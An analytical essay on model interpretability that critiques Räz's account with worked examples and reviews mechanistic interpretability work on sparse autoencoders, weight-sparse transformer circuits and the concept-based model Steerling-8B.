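Lipton suspected that "interpretability" was ill-defined, and Krishnan argued that it was too unclear to be a goal in its own right. Räz replies by comparing interpretability to mathematical proof. Mathematicians prove different propositions by very different methods, but they can check comparatively easily whether a given proof is acceptable. Räz argues that people likewise gain interpretability in different ways, and that for each kind of model they can say clearly what they have understood.

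The comparison between interpretable models and proofs answers the charge that interpretability is ill-defined. It works because all proofs have to establish their conclusion, and all interpretable models allow people to answer what-if questions and anticipate how the function behaves. The experiments on guessing a model's output test part of this ability. Lipton could accept most of the reply, because he only asked people to specify which notion of interpretability they meant. The reply does not affect Krishnan's argument for pursuing the benefits of interpretability directly.

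Räz also thinks that grasping a whole function is better than having local explanations, if the models are otherwise equally good. He argues in his chapter that someone who understands the whole function already has the answer to every counterfactual question about it, so separate counterfactual explanations are superfluous. This is logically true, but people may not be able to work out the answers. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked their participants to change one input so that the network gave the other answer. On the wine task, participants given weights succeeded in 43.6 per cent of trials and those given trees in 26.8 per cent. Some failures must have occurred because the formula or tree did not match the network exactly, but working backwards from an output was plainly hard even with simple models. A customer who has the full formula for her credit score may still want to be told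 which change would get her the phone contract.

His chapter gives a better reason for wanting the whole function. With a counterfactual explanation, the customer learns what she should change, taking the predictor as given. If she can see the predictor, she can also ask why the company used it when another might have accepted her.

### What Räz leaves out

Räz sets aside two complaints about the instability of simple models. Lipton's is that a weight, such as the one for flu vaccination, may change sign when someone adds age to the inputs. The second draws on Breiman's finding that a decision tree may look quite different if a few of the training cases change. Räz replies that these are problems about understanding the world with a model, and that people can still ask whether they understand whichever tree the training produces.

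This is fair if the model stays the same. A court that adopts a short list of rules can learn them once. But if a hospital retrains its tree every month, doctors may have to learn a new one each time, and what they remember of the old one could mislead them. Correlated inputs can also make a single fixed formula harder to read. The eight-input model of New York flats gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, because it also had separate inputs for bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought the negative weight might have confused people or looked like a mistake.

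Räz limits his analysis to regression, where the output is a continuous quantity such as a price, and leaves classification to later work. Some of what he says about linear models changes for classification. In a logistic regression, an input that adds 1 to the log odds raises a risk of 10 per cent to about 23 per cent and a risk of 50 per cent to about 73 per cent. The effect is constant in log odds, but in probabilities it depends on all the other inputs. A statistician working in log odds can still reason from the part to the whole, which is what made linear models special, but a patient who thinks in percentages cannot.

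Linear models can fit the data perfectly if they have enough inputs, so his claim that they "intrinsically do not overfit the data" is wrong as it stands. He contrasts them with trees, which he says are not intrinsically interpretable because a tree that grows without limit can fit any dataset perfectly. Elsewhere he says more cautiously that linear models do not overfit to the same extent. But if three flats sold for 100, 110 and 190 thousand euros, a linear model could fit those prices exactly using only the last digit of the seller's phone number and the day of the week.

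| Flat | Last digit | Day of sale (Monday = 1) | Price (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 110 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 190 |

The formula 84 − 6 · digit + 34 · day gives all three prices exactly, but it would be useless for predicting the price of a fourth flat. In general, a linear model with as many parameters as data points can fit every point exactly, unless some of the inputs duplicate one another. This was a practical risk in Breiman's ozone project, where 450 weather variables would have produced more than 100,000 squares and products, while seven years contain only about 2,560 days.

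The phone-number formula is also easy to understand, so overfitting and interpretability are separate matters. A tree with a million leaves is hard to read because of its size, whether or not it predicts well, and so is a linear model with a million weights. The remaining difference is practical, in that the training algorithm determines how large a tree becomes, while the modeller fixes the maximum size of a linear model by choosing the inputs. Correcting Räz on this point does not affect his two paradigms, because they depend on how people grasp the functions. The correction also brings his view closer to Lipton's, since neither kind of model is interpretable at every size.

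### A network that is also a MARS model

Räz places deep neural networks at the low end of all four dimensions. They usually have many inputs and parameters, are highly non-linear, and capture interactions between many inputs. He expects that understanding them will take both formal analysis and visualisation, as it does for MARS and additive models, and that researchers will have to go beyond the linear paradigm.

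None of this follows from the mere fact that something is a neural network. Consider a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, area − 60)

h₂ = max(0, distance − 5)

price = 100 + 2 · h₁ − 5 · h₂

This is the MARS formula for the flats, written as a network. For each flat, the network gives the same price as the formula, such as 135 for a flat of 80 square metres at 6 kilometres. The network is additive, and anyone who understands the formula understands the network.

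Now add a unit in a second layer that takes the first two units as its inputs:

h₃ = max(0, h₁ − 4 · h₂)

A flat of 80 square metres has h₁ = 20. At 6 kilometres from the centre h₂ is 1, so h₃ = 20 − 4 = 16. At 12 kilometres h₂ is 7, and since 20 − 28 is negative, h₃ is 0. Let the network use the new unit like this, with the second layer passing on h₁ and h₂ unchanged:

price = 100 + h₁ − 5 · h₂ + h₃

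| Area | 3 km | 6 km | 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | 100 | 95 | 65 |
| 80 m² | 140 | 131 | 85 |
| 100 m² | 180 | 171 | 117 |

For the 80-square-metre flat, one more square metre adds 2,000 euros at 6 kilometres and 1,000 at 12 kilometres. The effect of area now depends on distance, so the function is no longer additive. No tree with a finite number of leaves can reproduce it, because a tree's output jumps from one constant to another. A MARS model cannot reproduce it either, because its formula can bend only where a single input passes a knot, while h₃ switches on at an area that depends on the distance.

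The function therefore belongs to none of Räz's four families, but it is still easy to describe. Every square metre above 60 adds 1,000 euros. Every square metre above a second threshold adds another 1,000 euros. This threshold is 60 square metres for flats up to 5 kilometres from the centre and rises by 4 square metres for each further kilometre. Each kilometre beyond the fifth also subtracts 5,000 euros. A reader who knows this can tell without calculating that extra space is worth more near the centre and that distance matters more for large flats than for small ones.

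A modeller could also draw a separate area curve for each of several distances. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes additive models along these lines, in which the effect of one input may depend on whether another meets a condition. In a study, 25 people, ranging from novices to experts, each answered five warm-up questions about such a model, and 83.2 per cent of their answers were correct. They had been given instructions and the model was artificial, so this is only slight evidence that people can cope with simple interactions.

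It becomes harder as the network grows. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on along a straight line in the plane of areas and distances. Units that mix the inputs have slanted lines. With k units, the lines divide the plane into as many as

1 + k + k(k − 1)/2

regions, with a different linear formula in each. That is 7 regions for 3 units, 56 for 10 and 5,051 for 100. Such a network has something of both of Räz's paradigms, because it partitions its inputs like a tree and is linear within each region. But when there are thousands of regions, the partition has no short description, and knowing the formula in one region says little about the next.

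The example favours the view that simple models and networks lie on a continuum. There is no number of units at which the network becomes a black box, and the same features make both a MARS model and the network hard to read. Räz speaks of an "interpretability spectrum", but his analysis doesn't fit a single scale well. The network with h₃ has a more complicated interaction than an additive model with 30 irregular curves, but far fewer parts, and his four dimensions don't determine which of the two is easier to understand. It would be more accurate to say that models vary by degrees in several respects, and that large networks are hard to interpret in all of them.

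Another reason the example is clear is that someone chose the units by hand. Training might instead produce a network that contains 5 · max(0, 0.4 · area − 24). This is the same function as 2 · max(0, area − 60), but a reader has to divide 24 by 0.4 to find that the effect starts at 60 square metres. A trained network might also contain dozens of units whose effects cancel out, which makes a simple function look complicated. The size of a network is therefore not a reliable guide to how complex its predictor function is.

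This difficulty hardly arises with a MARS model, because the algorithm can only produce formulas that people know how to break down into parts. For a trained network, someone first has to find out whether its function has a short description at all, and then look for it. Räz's account helps people recognise a good description, but it does not provide a method for finding one. A formula that matches the network on a few thousand flats would not be enough, because the two might still differ on all the others.

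## Readable structure in large networks, from 2022

Additive models and short rule lists can match black boxes on many tabular datasets, but no known rule list writes computer programs as well as a large language model. Developers of language models therefore cannot follow Rudin's advice to replace the black box with a simple model. Some researchers have instead looked for simple, readable parts inside the network.

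A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models take a text and return a probability for every possible next token. The usual kind is a transformer, which represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. A series of layers updates these activations. In each layer, attention heads copy information from the activations of other tokens, and neurons compute new quantities from the result. The model then turns the final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary.

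Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which representations and computations a trained network uses. Single neurons are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues explored the hypothesis that this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

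In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) contrast post hoc methods with intrinsic ones, which build readable structure into the model itself. They call a method intrinsic if the model computes its output through its readable components, so that changing a component directly changes the output.

### Directions inside an activation

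A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation, and most of the weights a are zero for any given token. Researchers label a direction by reading the texts in which it has a large weight. They have found directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states, for example.

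Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the collection contains three directions, labelled "French" (1, 0), "code" (0, 1) and "question" (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4.2) is close to 5 times "question", which is (3, 4). The difference of 0.2 in the second number is the reconstruction error. The activation also equals exactly 3 times "French" plus 4.2 times "code".

Which description is better depends on how much the method charges for each direction. One way to score a description is

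squared error + λ · (number of directions used)

With λ = 0.05, "question" alone scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 and "French" plus "code" scores 0.10, so the single direction has the better score. With λ = 0.03, the scores are 0.07 and 0.06, so the pair has the better score. But 5 times "question" plus 0.2 times "code" also fits exactly and scores 0.06, so a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether the text is in French.

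Researchers can test a direction by removing it from the activation or adding more of it, then running the rest of the network to see how the output changes. Suppose the score for a question mark is the sum of the two numbers in the activation, which is 7.2. Removing the "question" part leaves (0, 0.2), and the score drops to 0.2. Removing the "code" part of the other description instead leaves (3, 0), and the score drops to 3, so the test appears to support both descriptions. In this example, every direction affects the score unless it is at right angles to (1, 1). Such an intervention can therefore show that the output is sensitive to a direction without showing that the network computes with that direction as a unit, or that its label is right.

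There is some evidence that this is a practical problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and others from the same year, in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different sets of directions. Partly random autoencoders also did as well as fully trained ones on two common tests, one that uses a few directions to predict a property of the text and one that uses them to change the model's output. This undermines the tests more than it proves the directions meaningless, as did the experiments that randomised a network's weights to test saliency maps. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which sells an alternative, so they have an interest in the result.

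Gao, Meng and colleagues identify the reconstruction error as a further weakness. If someone puts the reconstructed activation back into the network, the later layers receive slightly different numbers and may give a different output. The readable description therefore describes a model close to the original, rather than the original itself. Researchers can at least measure this error for every activation, whereas LIME's coefficients did not show how badly the line fitted.

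### Transformers with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent the overlap. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every table of weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

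The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still do it. The algorithm froze every other unit at its average value, so those units could carry no information about the text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well overall. When the team instead disabled only the units in the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

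The whole circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines which mark the model predicts.

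The circuit for closing lists is more revealing. In Python, a list starts with a square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two brackets to close both. One attention head measures how common opening brackets are by averaging over all the tokens so far. Another head then checks whether the average is above a threshold, and if so, the model predicts two closing brackets. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15, it works like this:

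| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 14 | 0.21 | Two brackets, wrong |

The researchers worked out from the circuit that the model should make both mistakes, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Their correct prediction is much better evidence than a plausible label, because it could easily have been wrong. Someone who knows the circuit can also anticipate how the model will behave without running it, which meets de Regt and Dieks's criterion for this small part of the network.

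But the circuit explains only what these units do with lists. The channels that carry its signals have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team's diagram shows four of them. The channels in the quotation-mark circuit have 41, and its diagram shows nine. The other connections may matter in other kinds of text, and the team found that only some of the units kept the same meaning across all the training data. The team interpreted three circuits in detail, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

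A related problem is that one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether people can still explain weights individually, and reports that they can for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. Zero weights need no explanation. In Lipton's terms, such models come closer to being decomposable, though a model made of explainable weights may still be far too large to simulate.

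Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models, and have not managed to keep them readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. For a model of a given size, removing more connections made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Accuracy and interpretability clearly conflict here, although Rudin doubted that they generally do for tables of data. The trade-off is not completely fixed, because a wider model with the same number of non-zero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret.

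Sparse models might still help people understand dense ones. The team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They changed the unit in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked cases in a small model, but they suggest that the two kinds of network represent some things in corresponding ways.

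### A language model with named concepts

Madsen and colleagues kept most of an ordinary network and added a readable stage near the end. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters. Before it turns the final activation into scores for tokens, a "concept module" splits the activation into three parts:

activation = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The team named the known concepts, such as topics, tones and styles, before training. The unknown concepts are directions that the model learns without labels, and the residual is whatever remains. Since the last step is linear, the score for a token is also a sum. For the token "goal", the concept "football" might contribute 3.6, "newspaper report" 0.5, the unknown concepts 2.0 and the residual 0.4, for a total of 6.5.

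The team got the names by using a language model to tag 44 million short passages, which produced 14 million different tags. They grouped these into about 33,700 concepts and trained another model to label the whole training text, about 11 billion passages. Steerling-8B was trained to predict the concepts in a passage as well as its missing words. It was also penalized for using the unknown concepts to repeat information in the known ones. Training randomly removed the residual some of the time to keep the model from depending on it too much.

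The exact sum is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the module defines the residual as whatever the concepts leave over. The three parts therefore have to add up to the original activation, just as a sparse autoencoder's directions and reconstruction error do. Steerling-8B differs in that it was trained to put more of its prediction into the concepts, and people chose the names of the known concepts in advance.

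Madsen and colleagues accept that exact sums are not enough. They call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, only if

- the variables in the explanation take part in producing the output,
- the explanation correctly predicts what changing them would do,
- training has prepared the model for such changes,
- the human descriptions of the variables are accurate, and
- the variables account for a stated share of the prediction, with the rest reported.

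They add that this is not a claim that people can understand the entire model.

On the last condition, the concepts accounted for 88 per cent of the scores before the model learned to follow instructions and 89 per cent afterwards. But these figures include the unknown concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one. In the example with "goal", the concepts account for 94 per cent of the score, and the named concepts for only 63 per cent. The team also tried removing the residual, which would have raised the figure to 100 per cent, but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it.

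The evidence for the names is mixed. In one study, people saw only the words most typical of each concept and rated whether they formed a recognisable idea. They rated 55 per cent of the concepts as recognisable, 27 per cent as borderline and 17 per cent as incoherent. Other participants rated how well names fitted these word lists, and gave the team's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that people had written. These ratings show that the names suit the words in the training text, but not that the model uses each concept as its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues note that a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender. The sum would still correctly show how much the concept contributed, but someone checking for bias would see only "sports".

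Steerling-8B also learns differently from most language models. It fills in tokens that have been randomly replaced with a mask, rather than always predicting the next token. The mask provides a natural baseline for measuring how much each input matters, and the team uses it for integrated gradients. The Shapley values for the share function depended on an arbitrary choice of baseline, whereas Steerling-8B learns in training that a mask means there is no information at that position. This is only a partial solution, because the path from mask to word passes through blends of the two that don't occur in training.

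### What the concepts cost and whether they work

Madsen and colleagues conclude that a model can be both interpretable and competitive. The table gives the average benchmark scores they report for Steerling-8B and for freely available models of similar size, before and after the models were trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Before (seven benchmarks) | After (six benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
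| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B is about 11 per cent below the average of the other models in the first column and 26 per cent below it in the second. The others used two to 16 times as much computation in training, so the concepts cannot be the only reason for the gap, but the table doesn't show how much of the gap they explain.

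The team's experiments with smaller models are a fairer test, because the team trained models with and without the concept module on the same data. They report that the module lowers accuracy slightly and that this loss does not grow with size. The trend is hard to interpret, though, because the module makes up about 89 per cent of a model with ten million parameters but only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at the greatest disadvantage, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it probably makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

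They also tested whether they could control the model through its concepts. They picked 72 concepts at random and added each one's direction to the activations while the model wrote. Another language model gave the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The combined score is low if either rating is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
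|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Adding the direction, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Adding the direction, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

At first, adding a direction brought the concept into the text but made the writing worse. Roughly a third of concepts, generally less frequent ones, did not become active in the module however strong the intervention was. The team attributed this to the absence of such interventions in training. Training the model to respond to them helped, but the combined score was still no better than the score for naming the concept in the prompt.

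This result is useful for the debate about inherently interpretable models. The concepts were part of the computation from the start, and each one's effect on the final scores was known exactly. But the researchers could not reliably predict the effect of adding a concept earlier in the network, because the later layers also responded to the change.

### From readable parts to the whole function

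The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that explainable AI has tended to divide the problem into pieces, and that this does not reveal how a trained system works as a whole. They want researchers to combine several strategies for discovering mechanisms, as biologists do, to uncover how a system's parts are organised.

The bracket circuit is a good example of what they are asking for. Its parts are simple, but the researchers could predict the model's mistakes only because they knew how the parts fit together, and in particular that one part took an average. Knowing only that the network contained a bracket detector and a unit for the depth of a list would have given them no reason to expect trouble with long lists.

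Gao, Meng and colleagues observe that intervening on components gives explanations so fine-grained that researchers struggle to combine them into an account of the model's overall behaviour. A collection of 10,000 directions contains about 50 million pairs, any of which might interact, and reading the label for each direction doesn't reveal these interactions.

Steerling-8B's last step avoids the problem because it only adds up the contributions of concepts. A person could read the names of all its known concepts in a little over nine hours, at one name a second. A single prediction is easier still to read, since it uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts. But to anticipate what the model will write, the reader would also have to know which texts activate which concepts, and the layers that determine this are as hard to read as those of any other transformer. Like the network that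 compared birds with prototypes, Steerling-8B has what Grote calls moderate interpretability by design.

The hospital readmission model was also too long to read in full, but each of its terms took recorded facts about a patient as input. The inputs to Steerling-8B's sum are the outputs of a black box. The module therefore improves two of Räz's four dimensions, interactions and linearity, only if the concepts count as the inputs. They do not count as the inputs for anyone who wants to understand the whole predictor function.

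People may still be able to understand a large network in the way they understand a large computer program, by knowing what the main parts do and how they depend on one another, without remembering every line. A language model might have similar high-level organisation, and researchers might find it by grouping directions or circuits. They would then have to test this coarser description by using it to predict behaviour they had not yet seen, as the OpenAI team did with its account of the brackets. Gao and colleagues think that people may need automated help to understand the very large circuits behind complex behaviour. If another model summarises the circuits, people will again have to ask whether the summary is faithful.

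In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Iwan Williams and colleagues argue that philosophers should be continuing partners in this research, helping to clarify its concepts and improve its methods. The word "concept" is one that they could help clarify. Madsen and colleagues treat a concept as a variable in the model paired with a description for people. Asking whether a model "has the concept of sports" may then mean asking whether it has a variable that affects its output, whether the description fits that variable, or both. An experiment showing that the variable affects the output can easily be mistaken for evidence that the description fits.

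Clearer concepts will not settle everything, though. Philosophers could have said in advance that a good reconstruction need not reveal the network's own units, but researchers needed an experiment with random directions to find out how little the usual tests distinguished between the two. Kästner and Crook's proposal has a similar limit. Biologists' strategies work when an organism has parts with fairly stable roles, and researchers have to discover whether a given network has such parts.

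### Another kind of post hoc explanation?

Sparse autoencoders are post hoc because researchers train them after the model is finished. Gao, Meng and colleagues group them with LIME and SHAP for this reason and because all three rely on approximations. Madsen and colleagues agree, and also object that nothing in ordinary training makes the directions an autoencoder finds match the units the network computes with.

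LIME and SHAP use only inputs and outputs, so they could give identical explanations for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Researchers who study inner directions and circuits can tell such networks apart, and can therefore explain to an engineer how each one works.

Rudin argues that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. This argument is harder to apply to explanations of a language model's mechanisms. A perfect account of them would describe the same computation and might be longer than the list of weights, so it would not be a simpler replacement for the model. Her worry about imperfect explanations still applies, because a label such as "sports" does not indicate the cases where it is wrong.

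Models built with readable structure also need analysis after training. The OpenAI team trained its models to be sparse, but had to find each circuit with a search algorithm, remove unnecessary units by hand and work out what the rest did. Steerling-8B's unknown concepts have no meaning until someone examines them. Neither approach explains why training led to these parts and not others, which is the problem that Stein and Raidl call learning opacity.

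The survey's test is whether changing a readable component changes the output. This does not separate the two approaches cleanly, because a few neurons in a dense network also pass. They happen to be readable, and changing any neuron can change the output. Designers can make such components more common and penalise a network for storing information elsewhere, but they cannot guarantee that everything a capable model does has a short description. Gao and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that more capable language models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".
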